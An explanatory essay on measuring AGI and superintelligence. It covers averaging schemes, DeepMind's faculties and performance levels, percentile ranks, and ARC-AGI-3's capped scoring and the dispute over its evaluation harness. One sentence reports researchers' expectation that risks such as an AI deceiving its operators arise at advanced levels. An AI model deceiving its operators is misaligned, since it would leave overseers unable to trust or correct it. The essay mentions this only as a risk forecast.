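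Another option is to rank AI systems against each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gathered the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing because some tests didn't exist when the older models came out, and developers had stopped reporting others by the time newer models arrived. Only 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks. An IQ based on such a group would show how a model compares with other models, so a model with an IQ of 100 one year would probably have a much lower one the next.

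### An average that penalizes gaps

Because the AGI Score is a plain average, a high total can hide a severe gap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the ten domain scores along with the total.

Stricter averages are also possible. A generalized mean has this form:

Mₚ = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

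Here n is the number of domains, and sᵢ is the system's score in domain i as a fraction of the maximum. The number p sets how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest domains count for more. If a system scores 100% in one domain and 25% in another, Mₚ is 62.5% when p is 1, 50% when p is near 0 (the geometric mean), and 40% when p is −1 (the harmonic mean).

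The coherence-adjusted score averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which avoids choosing a single p. It is about 7% for GPT-4 and about 24% for GPT-5, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%.

Most of GPT-5's drop is due to its zero in long-term memory storage. When p is 0 or less, a single zero makes the whole mean zero, so half of p's range adds almost nothing to the score. If GPT-5 gained one point in memory storage, its ordinary score would rise by one percentage point, but its coherence-adjusted score would roughly double, to just under 50%. A first bit of long-term memory may well be worth more than another point in something a system already does well, but it is harder to believe that it would double the system's general intelligence.

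Using a different average doesn't remove the cap. A generalized mean always lies between the lowest and highest domain scores, so it can't exceed 100%, and it reaches 100% only when every domain does. A system has to fix its gaps earlier to make progress on this scale, but once it has none, both averages give it the same score.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in March 2026, argued that existing benchmarks leave out parts of human cognition and compare AI too loosely with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic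 ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues include some of the same abilities under other headings. For example, they test the understanding of other people's beliefs as part of reasoning. The two groups disagree more clearly about speed, which makes up a tenth of the AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it on every kind of task.

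They also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search when they test a model's memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with whatever tools its developer built in, because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent. The choice can change a result a lot. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar problems, came from a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. With the standard setup it scored 62.7%, according to the AGI Society.

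Burnell and colleagues would keep the test tasks private and have an independent party check both the tasks and the results. Their score for each faculty, the percentage of people a system beats, is more informative than the AGI Score's steps of 0%, 1% and 2%, and more precise than the five levels DeepMind proposed in 2023, but only within the human range:

| Result on a reasoning test | Points on the AGI Score's scale for Raven's puzzles | Percentage of people beaten |
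|---|---|---|
| Better than 60% of people | 1 out of 2 | 60% |
| Better than 92% of people | 2 out of 2 | 92% |
| Slightly better than the best person | 2 out of 2 | 100% |
| Ten times better than the best person | 2 out of 2 | 100% |

Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusions about a system that reached the top of their scale, with scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

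The paper contains no scores for real systems, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. Good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce. When DeepMind released the framework, it launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to get more of them.

Burnell and colleagues also expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that people lack. If such a process helps a system to reason or remember, tests of those faculties should show the benefit. If it lets the system do something that no person can do, there will be no human results to compare with the system's.

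## Percentile levels and the single superhuman tier

Burnell and colleagues built on a DeepMind scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. It sorts AI systems into levels instead of giving each a percentage. Researchers still use the levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents, reproduces the thresholds for each level.

### Performance and generality

The scale rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. It has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. The examples in the table are from September 2023.

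| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
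| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system at Level 5 counts as ASI. This is a lower bar than Genewein and colleagues set, because the system has to outperform only individuals, not large groups of experts.

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the percentage of tasks required, but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%.

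Suppose a system must reach a level on 90% of tasks to be rated at that level, and a benchmark has 100 tasks. A system beats everyone on 89 tasks and beats 60% of skilled adults on the other 11. It misses Levels 3, 4 and 5 by one task each, so it is only a Competent AGI. If it learns to beat everyone on one more task, it jumps straight to ASI. A general system's level therefore indicates little about its strengths until they cover almost all tasks.

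*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality more finely, into five levels based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered. These levels would show the system's progress from 50 tasks to 89, but not how far it surpasses people on any of them.

### Chess, Go and proteins

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Morris and colleagues still put both machines at Level 4. They call their placings approximate and don't explain these two. One possible reason is that each machine lost a game in its match. But their AlphaGo entry also cites a 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the levels, call AlphaGo superhuman.

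Level 5 includes AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence. It also includes the chess program Stockfish and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the rest. Chess ratings can show that difference because they continue above the human range, but the levels can't because both programs are at Level 5.

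The levels don't depend on performance alone. Calculator software outperforms every person at arithmetic but is at Level 0 because it isn't AI.

Morris and colleagues also consider tasks that no human can do. Their examples include decoding people's thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals by analyzing their calls and movements. A system that can do such a task outperforms all humans at it, so it is superhuman at that task.

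This makes Level 5 very easy to reach on some tasks. A system that correctly decodes one thought in a hundred counts as superhuman, and so does one that decodes all of them. The percentile isn't defined for this task, because the reference group is adults who have the skill, and no adult has it.

### A percentile is a rank

Like Burnell and colleagues' scores, the levels rank a system by the percentage of a reference group that it beats. How far it outscores each person does not affect its rank.

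Percentiles don't require a common unit, so we can use them to compare a system's chess with its essay writing. They also stay the same if a test's designers stretch its scale without changing the order of the results. But because percentiles depend only on that order, they can't show how big the gaps between results are.

### The width of each level

How much improvement each level covers depends on how people's results are distributed. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average and the 99th is 2.33, a difference of about 1.05. If all 8 billion people in the world had the skill, the best of them would be about 6.33 standard deviations above the average, or 4.0 above the 99th percentile.

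| Level | Share of people in this range | Standard deviations above average | Width | Problems per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 40% | 0 to 1.28 | 1.28 | 20 to 25.1 |
| Expert | 9% | 1.28 to 2.33 | 1.05 | 25.1 to 29.3 |
| Exceptional | 1% | 2.33 to 6.33 | 4.0 | 29.3 to 45.3 |
| Superhuman | None | Above 6.33 | No limit | More than 45.3 |

The Exceptional level is almost four times as wide as the Expert level. It ranges from someone just inside the top 1%, a group of 80 million people in this example, to the second-best person in the world. An AI system could therefore improve a great deal without leaving Level 4.

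Level 5 has no upper limit. A system that solves 46 problems an hour, slightly more than the best person, is at the same level as one that solves 46,000. Yet the scale divides the range from the average person to the best one, about 25 problems an hour, into three levels.

The width of Level 4 is less certain than that of the other levels. It depends on how many people have the skill, which is usually far fewer than 8 billion. If only a million do, the best of them would be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, and Level 4 would be 2.4 standard deviations wide. Bell curves also tend to fit people near the average better than the very best, who may be further ahead than the curve predicts.

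### Skilled adults or all adults

The levels would mean something quite different if Morris and colleagues compared AI with all adults. Suppose that a share s of adults have a skill, and that each of them is better at it than anyone without it. A percentile among skilled adults then converts into one among all adults as follows:

P(all) = 100 − s × (100 − P(skilled))

| Level | Percentile among skilled adults | Among all adults, if 10% have the skill | Among all adults, if 1% have the skill |
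|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th | 95th | 99.5th |
| Expert | 90th | 99th | 99.9th |
| Exceptional | 99th | 99.9th | 99.99th |

If one adult in ten can program, a system rated Competent among programmers is better than 95% of all adults, so it would be rated Expert when compared with everyone. If only one adult in a hundred can program, the same system would be rated Exceptional. Only the boundary of Level 5 stays the same, because the best programmer is the best in both groups.

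It is easy to compare a system with people in general instead of with people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues define their levels by comparison with skilled people, but they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, so DALL-E 2 might have been only Competent compared with professional illustrators, especially since it often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

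The definition also leaves open how good someone has to be to count as skilled. In chess, the comparison group could be everyone who knows the rules or only people who play in tournaments. A system at the 99th percentile of the first group might play only as well as an average tournament player.

### How good is the best person?

Placing a system at Level 5 requires knowing how well the best person does the task. This is fairly easy in chess and Go, since millions of people play and tournaments show who is strongest. There are no world championships for diagnosing rare diseases or reviewing contracts, so researchers have to recruit people and test them.

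Expert baselines usually come from small samples. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, used 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a serious effort by the field's standards, but the best of two or three attempts may be far below what the best researcher in the world could do.

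Beating a small sample of experts is weak evidence that a system has reached a high percentile. If a system is better than a fraction p of all experts, its chance of beating everyone in a random sample of n experts is pⁿ. A system that is better than 88% of experts therefore has about a 5% chance of beating all 24 people in a sample (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). So if a system does beat all 24, researchers can be 95% confident only that it is better than about 88% of experts, which isn't enough for Level 3. To show with the same confidence that it has reached Level 4, it would have to beat all 299 people in a sample, and no sample is large enough to prove that a system is better than everyone.

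Researchers can do better than random sampling by looking for the best people, as *TasteVal* did to some extent. They then need to report whom they found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It warns that small samples make baselines noisy, and that a comparison with "experts" is hard to interpret unless it is clear what kind of experts they were.

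Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods lack the rigor and documentation needed to compare AI and human performance reliably. They apply this conclusion to claims of "super-human" performance. On the published evidence, many systems that look like Level 5 may therefore belong at Level 4 or lower.

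### What the levels are good for

Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing AI systems, and their levels make some arguments about AGI easier to follow. The claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI. Many other definitions, including the one Legg popularized, fit Competent AGI best, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind.

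Morris and colleagues also intended the levels for policymakers. They modeled them on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which gave engineers and regulators shared terms for partial automation. They associate each level with different risks. They expect Expert AGI to displace many workers, and most concerns about extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators, to arise with Exceptional AGI and ASI.

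Another of their principles is that a definition should describe a path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. The levels do this for the human range by replacing one threshold with several. But the path ends at Level 5, which is a single endpoint for everything above the human range.

Having a single superhuman tier had few drawbacks in 2023, when no general system was above Level 1 and the next few levels mattered most. A simple scale is also easier to agree on, and a Level 6 or 7 would have been hard to justify when nobody knew what such systems would be like.

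The missing stages matter more now. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. If proving something no mathematician had managed to prove counts as outperforming everyone, a system that does so once and a system that does so every hour are both at Level 5 in mathematics.

The lack of detail also makes the levels less useful for judging risk. Morris and colleagues worry that the first country to achieve ASI could gain a large military and political advantage. If a second country then built a barely superhuman system, both systems would count as ASI, even if the first country's had become far more capable in the meantime. A government that relied on the levels might conclude that the two countries were evenly matched.

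### Dividing the top level

Adding percentiles such as the 99.9th would divide Level 4 but not Level 5, because Level 5 systems already outperform all humans. Dividing Level 5 requires a measure of how much a system outperforms them.

One option is to keep counting standard deviations past the best person, as on an open-ended IQ scale. In the example of problems solved per hour, a system that solves 46 problems an hour is 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and one that solves 460 is 110 above. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare a model's strengths and weaknesses. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, people solved an average of 6.24 problems out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13.20 on average, for a score of (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5,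 or 1.99. Gemini 3 Pro solved 14.25 and scored 2.29.

But the exam has a ceiling, as IQ tests do. It has only 15 problems, so no system can score above 2.50, which is barely above the 99th percentile of a bell curve. Dividing the top level would require much harder tests, or tasks without a maximum score.

Morris, Altman and colleagues also propose capping all scores at a value such as 3. This makes sense for measuring how uneven a model's abilities are, because one enormous score would outweigh the rest, and the score could even be infinite on tasks that people can't do at all. But a cap of 3 is well below 6.33, the score of the best person among 8 billion. It would merge much of Level 4 with Level 5, so the capped scores would give even less information about superhuman systems than the original levels do.

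For its top level, superintelligence, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares an AI agent with groups of experts on each family of tasks. It calculates the agent's margin over the experts, accounting for the uncertainty in both results, and the agent passes if that margin reaches a set minimum. This makes a lucky result less likely to count as superhuman, but two agents that both pass get the same result on that criterion, however different their margins.

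A third approach is to grade the tasks by difficulty. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tie the difficulty of a question to the share of the world's population, p, that could answer it:

L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at difficulty 1, one in a hundred at difficulty 2, and so on. A question that only one person in 8 billion could answer has a difficulty of 9.9, so this scale would divide the range from the top 1% to the best person into almost eight steps. For a question that no one can answer, p is zero and the formula gives infinity.

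Even the steps within the human range are hard to measure. Romero and colleagues had no worldwide test results, so they asked language models to estimate them from the results of smaller groups. When they checked this method on groups with known results, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning questions and 12 to 16 on an international school test. Only 0.1% of people succeed at difficulty 3, so the errors on such questions would have to be far smaller than these averages for the estimates to be useful.

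The size of a step also varies between abilities. Romero and colleagues started with difficulty ratings from 0 to 5 that were supposed to have a base of about 10 for every ability. When they compared the ratings with their estimates of human success, the base was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume (how much work a task involves). At those rates, about one person in 3,500 could do a task with a knowledge rating of 5, but only one in 34 million could do one with a volume rating of 5.

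Anyone who adds a Level 6 and a Level 7 will face the same problem without human success rates to help. A sensible step might be solving ten times as many problems per hour for one task and making a tenth as many wrong diagnoses for another, but we can't use human performance to show that these two improvements are equally large.

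## Scores that compare AI with people and cut off the excess

Unlike a rank, a ratio to human performance shows how far ahead of people a system is on a task. But test designers often cut the ratio off near human level. A well-documented recent case is ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

### The games and the definition behind them

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and noticing what changes.

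Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols to keep a system from relying on what it has read.

The test is meant to measure how far AI is from AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Chollet that, in ARC Prize's summary, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills on unknown tasks. By this standard, a system that had memorized every textbook would do badly if it needed a million examples to learn a card game.

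The definition is still anchored to humans. "Any skill a human can" sets the range of tasks, and "as efficiently as a human can" sets the threshold. ARC Prize applied the first part literally when it chose the games. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, about ten per game, and considered a game only if at least two of them solved every level on their first attempt. This rule excluded any game that no person could solve.

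### From moves to a percentage

ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions, meaning moves that affect the game. Thinking is free, however long it takes. For each level that a system completes, its score is:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline is the median among the testers who completed that level. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the slower of the middle two. Testers who gave up don't affect the baseline, which helps explain why the average human tester scored only 48%. In one of the public games, 2 of 12 players finished.

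Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of the 50% a plain ratio would give. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Each game's score is then the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 1/21 of the score, or about 5%, and the last for 6/21, or about 29%. A system can't score more than the completed levels' share of the total weight, so if it fails only the last level, it can get at most 15/21, or about 71%. The total score is the unweighted average of all the game scores and runs from 0% to 100%.

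### What the cap removes

No level score can exceed 1.15. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions:

| Actions the AI uses | Score before the cap | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 25.00 | 1.15 |

A system reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, because 1/0.93² is about 1.15. With a baseline of 10 actions, saving a single one is already enough, and every further saving earns nothing. (The equation printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32 and reward savings of up to 13%. But the paper's text and the scoring rules both give 1.15 as the maximum for a level.)

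Even the extra 0.15 rarely affects the result, because no game score can exceed 100% and the extra can only make up for a weaker level in the same game. If a system earns 1.15 on each of the first five levels of a six-level game, it can take up to 26% more actions than the median person on the last level and still score 100% for the game.

An AI can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 even if it is less efficient than the median person on a few levels, as long as it finishes every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* therefore slightly overstates what a score of 100% means when it describes the AI as having beaten every level at or above the median person's efficiency.

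### The rule change of April 2026

ARC Prize originally compared AI with the second-best tester on each level and capped each level's score at 1.0. In April 2026, a few weeks after the test's release, it switched to a less strict baseline, the median tester, and raised the cap to 1.15.

One reason was luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and the wrong one made the shortest solution impossible. A tester who guessed right could set a baseline that better players would miss. The other reason was the cap. Someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one, fall short on that one, and still score below 100% because the excess didn't count.

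According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point. But the best AI systems were scoring below 1% at the time, so we can't infer much from this about the effect on a system scoring near 100%. Under the old rules, a system could score 100% only by matching the second-best tester on every level of every game. A score of 100% therefore requires less today than it would have in March.

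### From below 1% to 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the jump to 99.9% in September. In a run at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The 99.9% came from a run at a lower setting, even though Astra generally needs fewer actions at maximum effort. The 1.3-point gap may be chance, but a more efficient run can also score lower under the formula, because saving moves on levels where a system is already far ahead doesn't raise its score, while a few bad levels lower it.

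Astra's efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game. Astra was therefore far less efficient than the median person in money, though more efficient in moves. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the decision to count only actions "opinionated", since data, time, computing power and risk are resources too.

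ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

### The dispute over the harness

The gap between Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9% comes from the harness. This is the software that passes information to a model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The harness behind the 99.9%, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

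ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses out of its official results, arguing that a real AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It had good evidence that such help can make scores misleading. In a variant of one game, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, which the researchers hadn't seen, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

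Harnesses can raise scores on the public games in particular, since anyone can study those games first. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% with this harness and 13.33% without it. ARC Prize considers the public games easier than the private ones and doesn't use them for official scores. Its demonstration program gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

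The provider adapter is harder to dismiss. OpenAI says it changes two settings to match real-world performance better, and that neither change targets ARC-AGI-3. The adapter also arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, while a model without the adapter has to rely on its notes.

An adapter makes comparisons between models fairer only if every model gets one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the standard harness. OpenAI's results table puts the two numbers side by side. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the standard harness.

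The headline is still overstated. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% with the same standard harness, so the harness can't explain that difference. The model and the harness both contributed substantially.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, with labels. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that ARC Prize released in December for that model and two others:

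| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on the harness. The best models are within a few points of the cap with provider adapters, but their scores still differ clearly with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of the model that scored 100%. The test is also unsaturated in ARC Prize's open competition, where the winning programs can run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

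ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas rather than only apply known ones.

### Human-normalized scores in Atari games

Researchers were capping ratios to human performance years before ARC-AGI-3. For much of the 2010s, a standard test of learning systems was a set of 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. One game might award points in ones and another in thousands, so researchers converted them to a common scale:

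human-normalized score = (AI points − random points) / (human points − random points)

"Random points" are the points a program gets by pressing buttons at random. Random play scores 0% on this scale, and the human player scores 100%. Suppose random play earns 200 points in a game, a person earns 1,200 and an AI system earns 11,200. The system earns 11,000 points more than random play and the person earns 1,000 more, so the system's score is 11,000/1,000, or 1,100%.

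The scale has no upper limit, so a system could raise its average by getting better at games it had already mastered. Badia and colleagues wanted a system that could play all 57 games at least as well as a person, so they also used the version capped at human level. Agent57 was the first system to reach 100% on that version.

Without the cut-off, MuZero's average was about 896 percentage points higher than Agent57's. Because the average covers 57 games, a lead of about 51,000 percentage points in just one of them would be enough to produce that gap. A system that fell from 100% to 0% in six games would lose only 10.5 percentage points from its average. MuZero, for example, scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any points, but this hardly affected its average, which was in the thousands.

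### Why a cap makes sense

A test of generality shouldn't let a few enormous scores offset failures elsewhere. In an example from ARC Prize, people need 20 actions to finish a level, and an AI finishes it in 2 by exploiting a flaw in the game. The ratio is 10, and squaring it gives a score of 100.

Suppose this happens on the last level of a six-level game, and the system takes five times as many actions as people on every other level. Without the level cap, the last level alone would give it 100% for the game. With the cap, it gets (15 × 0.04 + 6 × 1.15)/21, or about 36%, which is a much better measure of how it played.

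Large ratios are also hard to compare between tasks. In some Atari games, a player who never loses a life can keep collecting points until the testers stop the game, so the ratio depends partly on how long they let it run. In Pong, a match ends when one side has 21 points. A person who plays well wins by a good margin, so even a perfect system can't score much above 100%. A system that gets 5,000% in a game without a points limit and 110% in Pong isn't necessarily better at the first game.

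A capped score can't show improvement above human level, but it suits these tests because their designers weren't trying to measure that. ARC Prize wanted to know how far AI was from human-level learning, and Badia and colleagues wanted to know whether one system could handle every game.

### What to publish beside a capped score

Test designers can publish both a capped score and an uncapped one with little extra work, because they already need the raw results to calculate the capped score. The three imaginary systems from the first section show how a few extra numbers would help. A equals people on all five tasks, B equals them on two and is ten times better on the other three, and C is 32 times better on one and fails the other four.

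| System | Capped score | Lowest result | Median result | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100% | 1 | 10 | 4.0 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest result shows whether a system has a serious gap. The median separates A from B, and C's one huge result doesn't affect it. But the median misses some progress. If B became 1,000 times better than people on two of its three best tasks, its median would still be 10.

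The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five results, would rise from 4.0 to about 25. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so a system with one failure gets the same score as a system with four. The capped score would differ between those systems, which is a good reason to publish both scores.

The most useful addition to ARC-AGI-3 results would be the number of actions that the AI and the people took on each level. Readers could then see whether a system that scored 100% used 1% fewer actions than people or 60% fewer. Each result should also list the harness, the cost and the time taken, because the score doesn't include them.

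Knowing the fewest actions that could solve each level would also help. ARC Prize already estimates this figure and used it to study how many moves people spend exploring. Suppose the median person needs 40 actions and the shortest solution takes 16. A perfect player would then be only 2.5 times as efficient as the median person, with a level score of 6.25 before the cap. The real limit is lower, because a new player has to spend some moves learning how the game works.

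ARC Prize based its formula on a measure from robot navigation that compares a robot's route with the shortest possible one. No route can be shorter, so the navigation measure never exceeds 100% and needs no cut-off. A similar score for ARC-AGI-3 would show how much room for improvement remains on each level. If two systems play close to the minimum, removing the cap won't separate them, and testers will need harder games.

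## Why a full score does not show a limit on intelligence

As a capped score nears 100%, it has less and less room to rise. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves a tenth of a point for all later progress. It is tempting to conclude that AI itself is running out of room near human level. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A measure reaches its highest value when a system matches people at everything on a list.
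2. AI systems are getting close to that value, and they gain less each year.
3. When gains in the score shrink, gains in intelligence are shrinking too.
4. So intelligence levels off at about human level.

Steps 1 and 2 can both be true, but step 3 is a mistake because a capped score leaves out any improvement above the human baseline.

### A score that levels off while ability keeps rising

Suppose a test has five equally weighted tasks and caps each result at the human baseline. In year 0, a system's results are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 times the baseline. Each result then rises by 0.2 times the baseline every year.

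| Year | Results as multiples of the human baseline | Capped score | Gain | Score without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 40% | | 40% |
| 1 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 76% | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 88% | 12 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 96% | 8 | 120% |
| 5 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 100% | 4 | 140% |
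| 6 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 100% | 0 | 160% |

The system improves at the same rate throughout, but the gains in its capped score shrink steadily to zero. The slowdown starts in year 2, when the score is 76%, because the system has already passed human level on one task. A capped score can therefore understate progress long before it reaches 100%.

A flat score doesn't show that ability is still rising, either. If the system had stopped improving in year 5, its capped score in year 6 would be the same.

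Even a real slowdown wouldn't prove that machines can't go further. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers a future in which the best algorithms still fail to beat people in every field, despite enormous computing power. The paper draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a system's rate of improvement depends on both the effort put into improving it and how well it responds, so a different algorithm might respond better. The paper concludes that if AGI is possible, superintelligence almost surely is too.

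### The weakest ability decides the date

The system in the table reaches 100% in year 5, when its weakest result reaches the human baseline. By then its strongest result is 1.8 times the baseline. This lead can be much larger if abilities grow by a constant percentage. Suppose a system's strongest ability is at 8 times human level, its weakest is at one sixteenth of human level, and both double every year. The weakest reaches human level after four years, when the strongest is at 128 times human level.

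If all abilities grow at the same percentage rate, today's results are enough to calculate that lead:

lead of the strongest ability when the weakest reaches human level = strongest result today / weakest result today

A longer list of required abilities also tends to delay a full score. Suppose each ability is equally likely to reach human level at any time in the next 20 years, independently of the others. On average, a single ability takes 10 years, the last of ten takes about 18, and the last of a hundred takes almost 20. With a hundred abilities, a typical one would therefore have been above human level for about a decade before the score was full.

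Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI requires human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. But they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

A system that has just reached 100% will probably be far above people in at least some areas, though its lead won't be large everywhere. Developers may put most of their effort into its weakest abilities, which would narrow its lead in the others. Some tasks, such as spelling, also leave little room to improve on what people can already do.

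### Are people universal explainers?

Some arguments that human level is special don't depend on test scores. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything any machine could.

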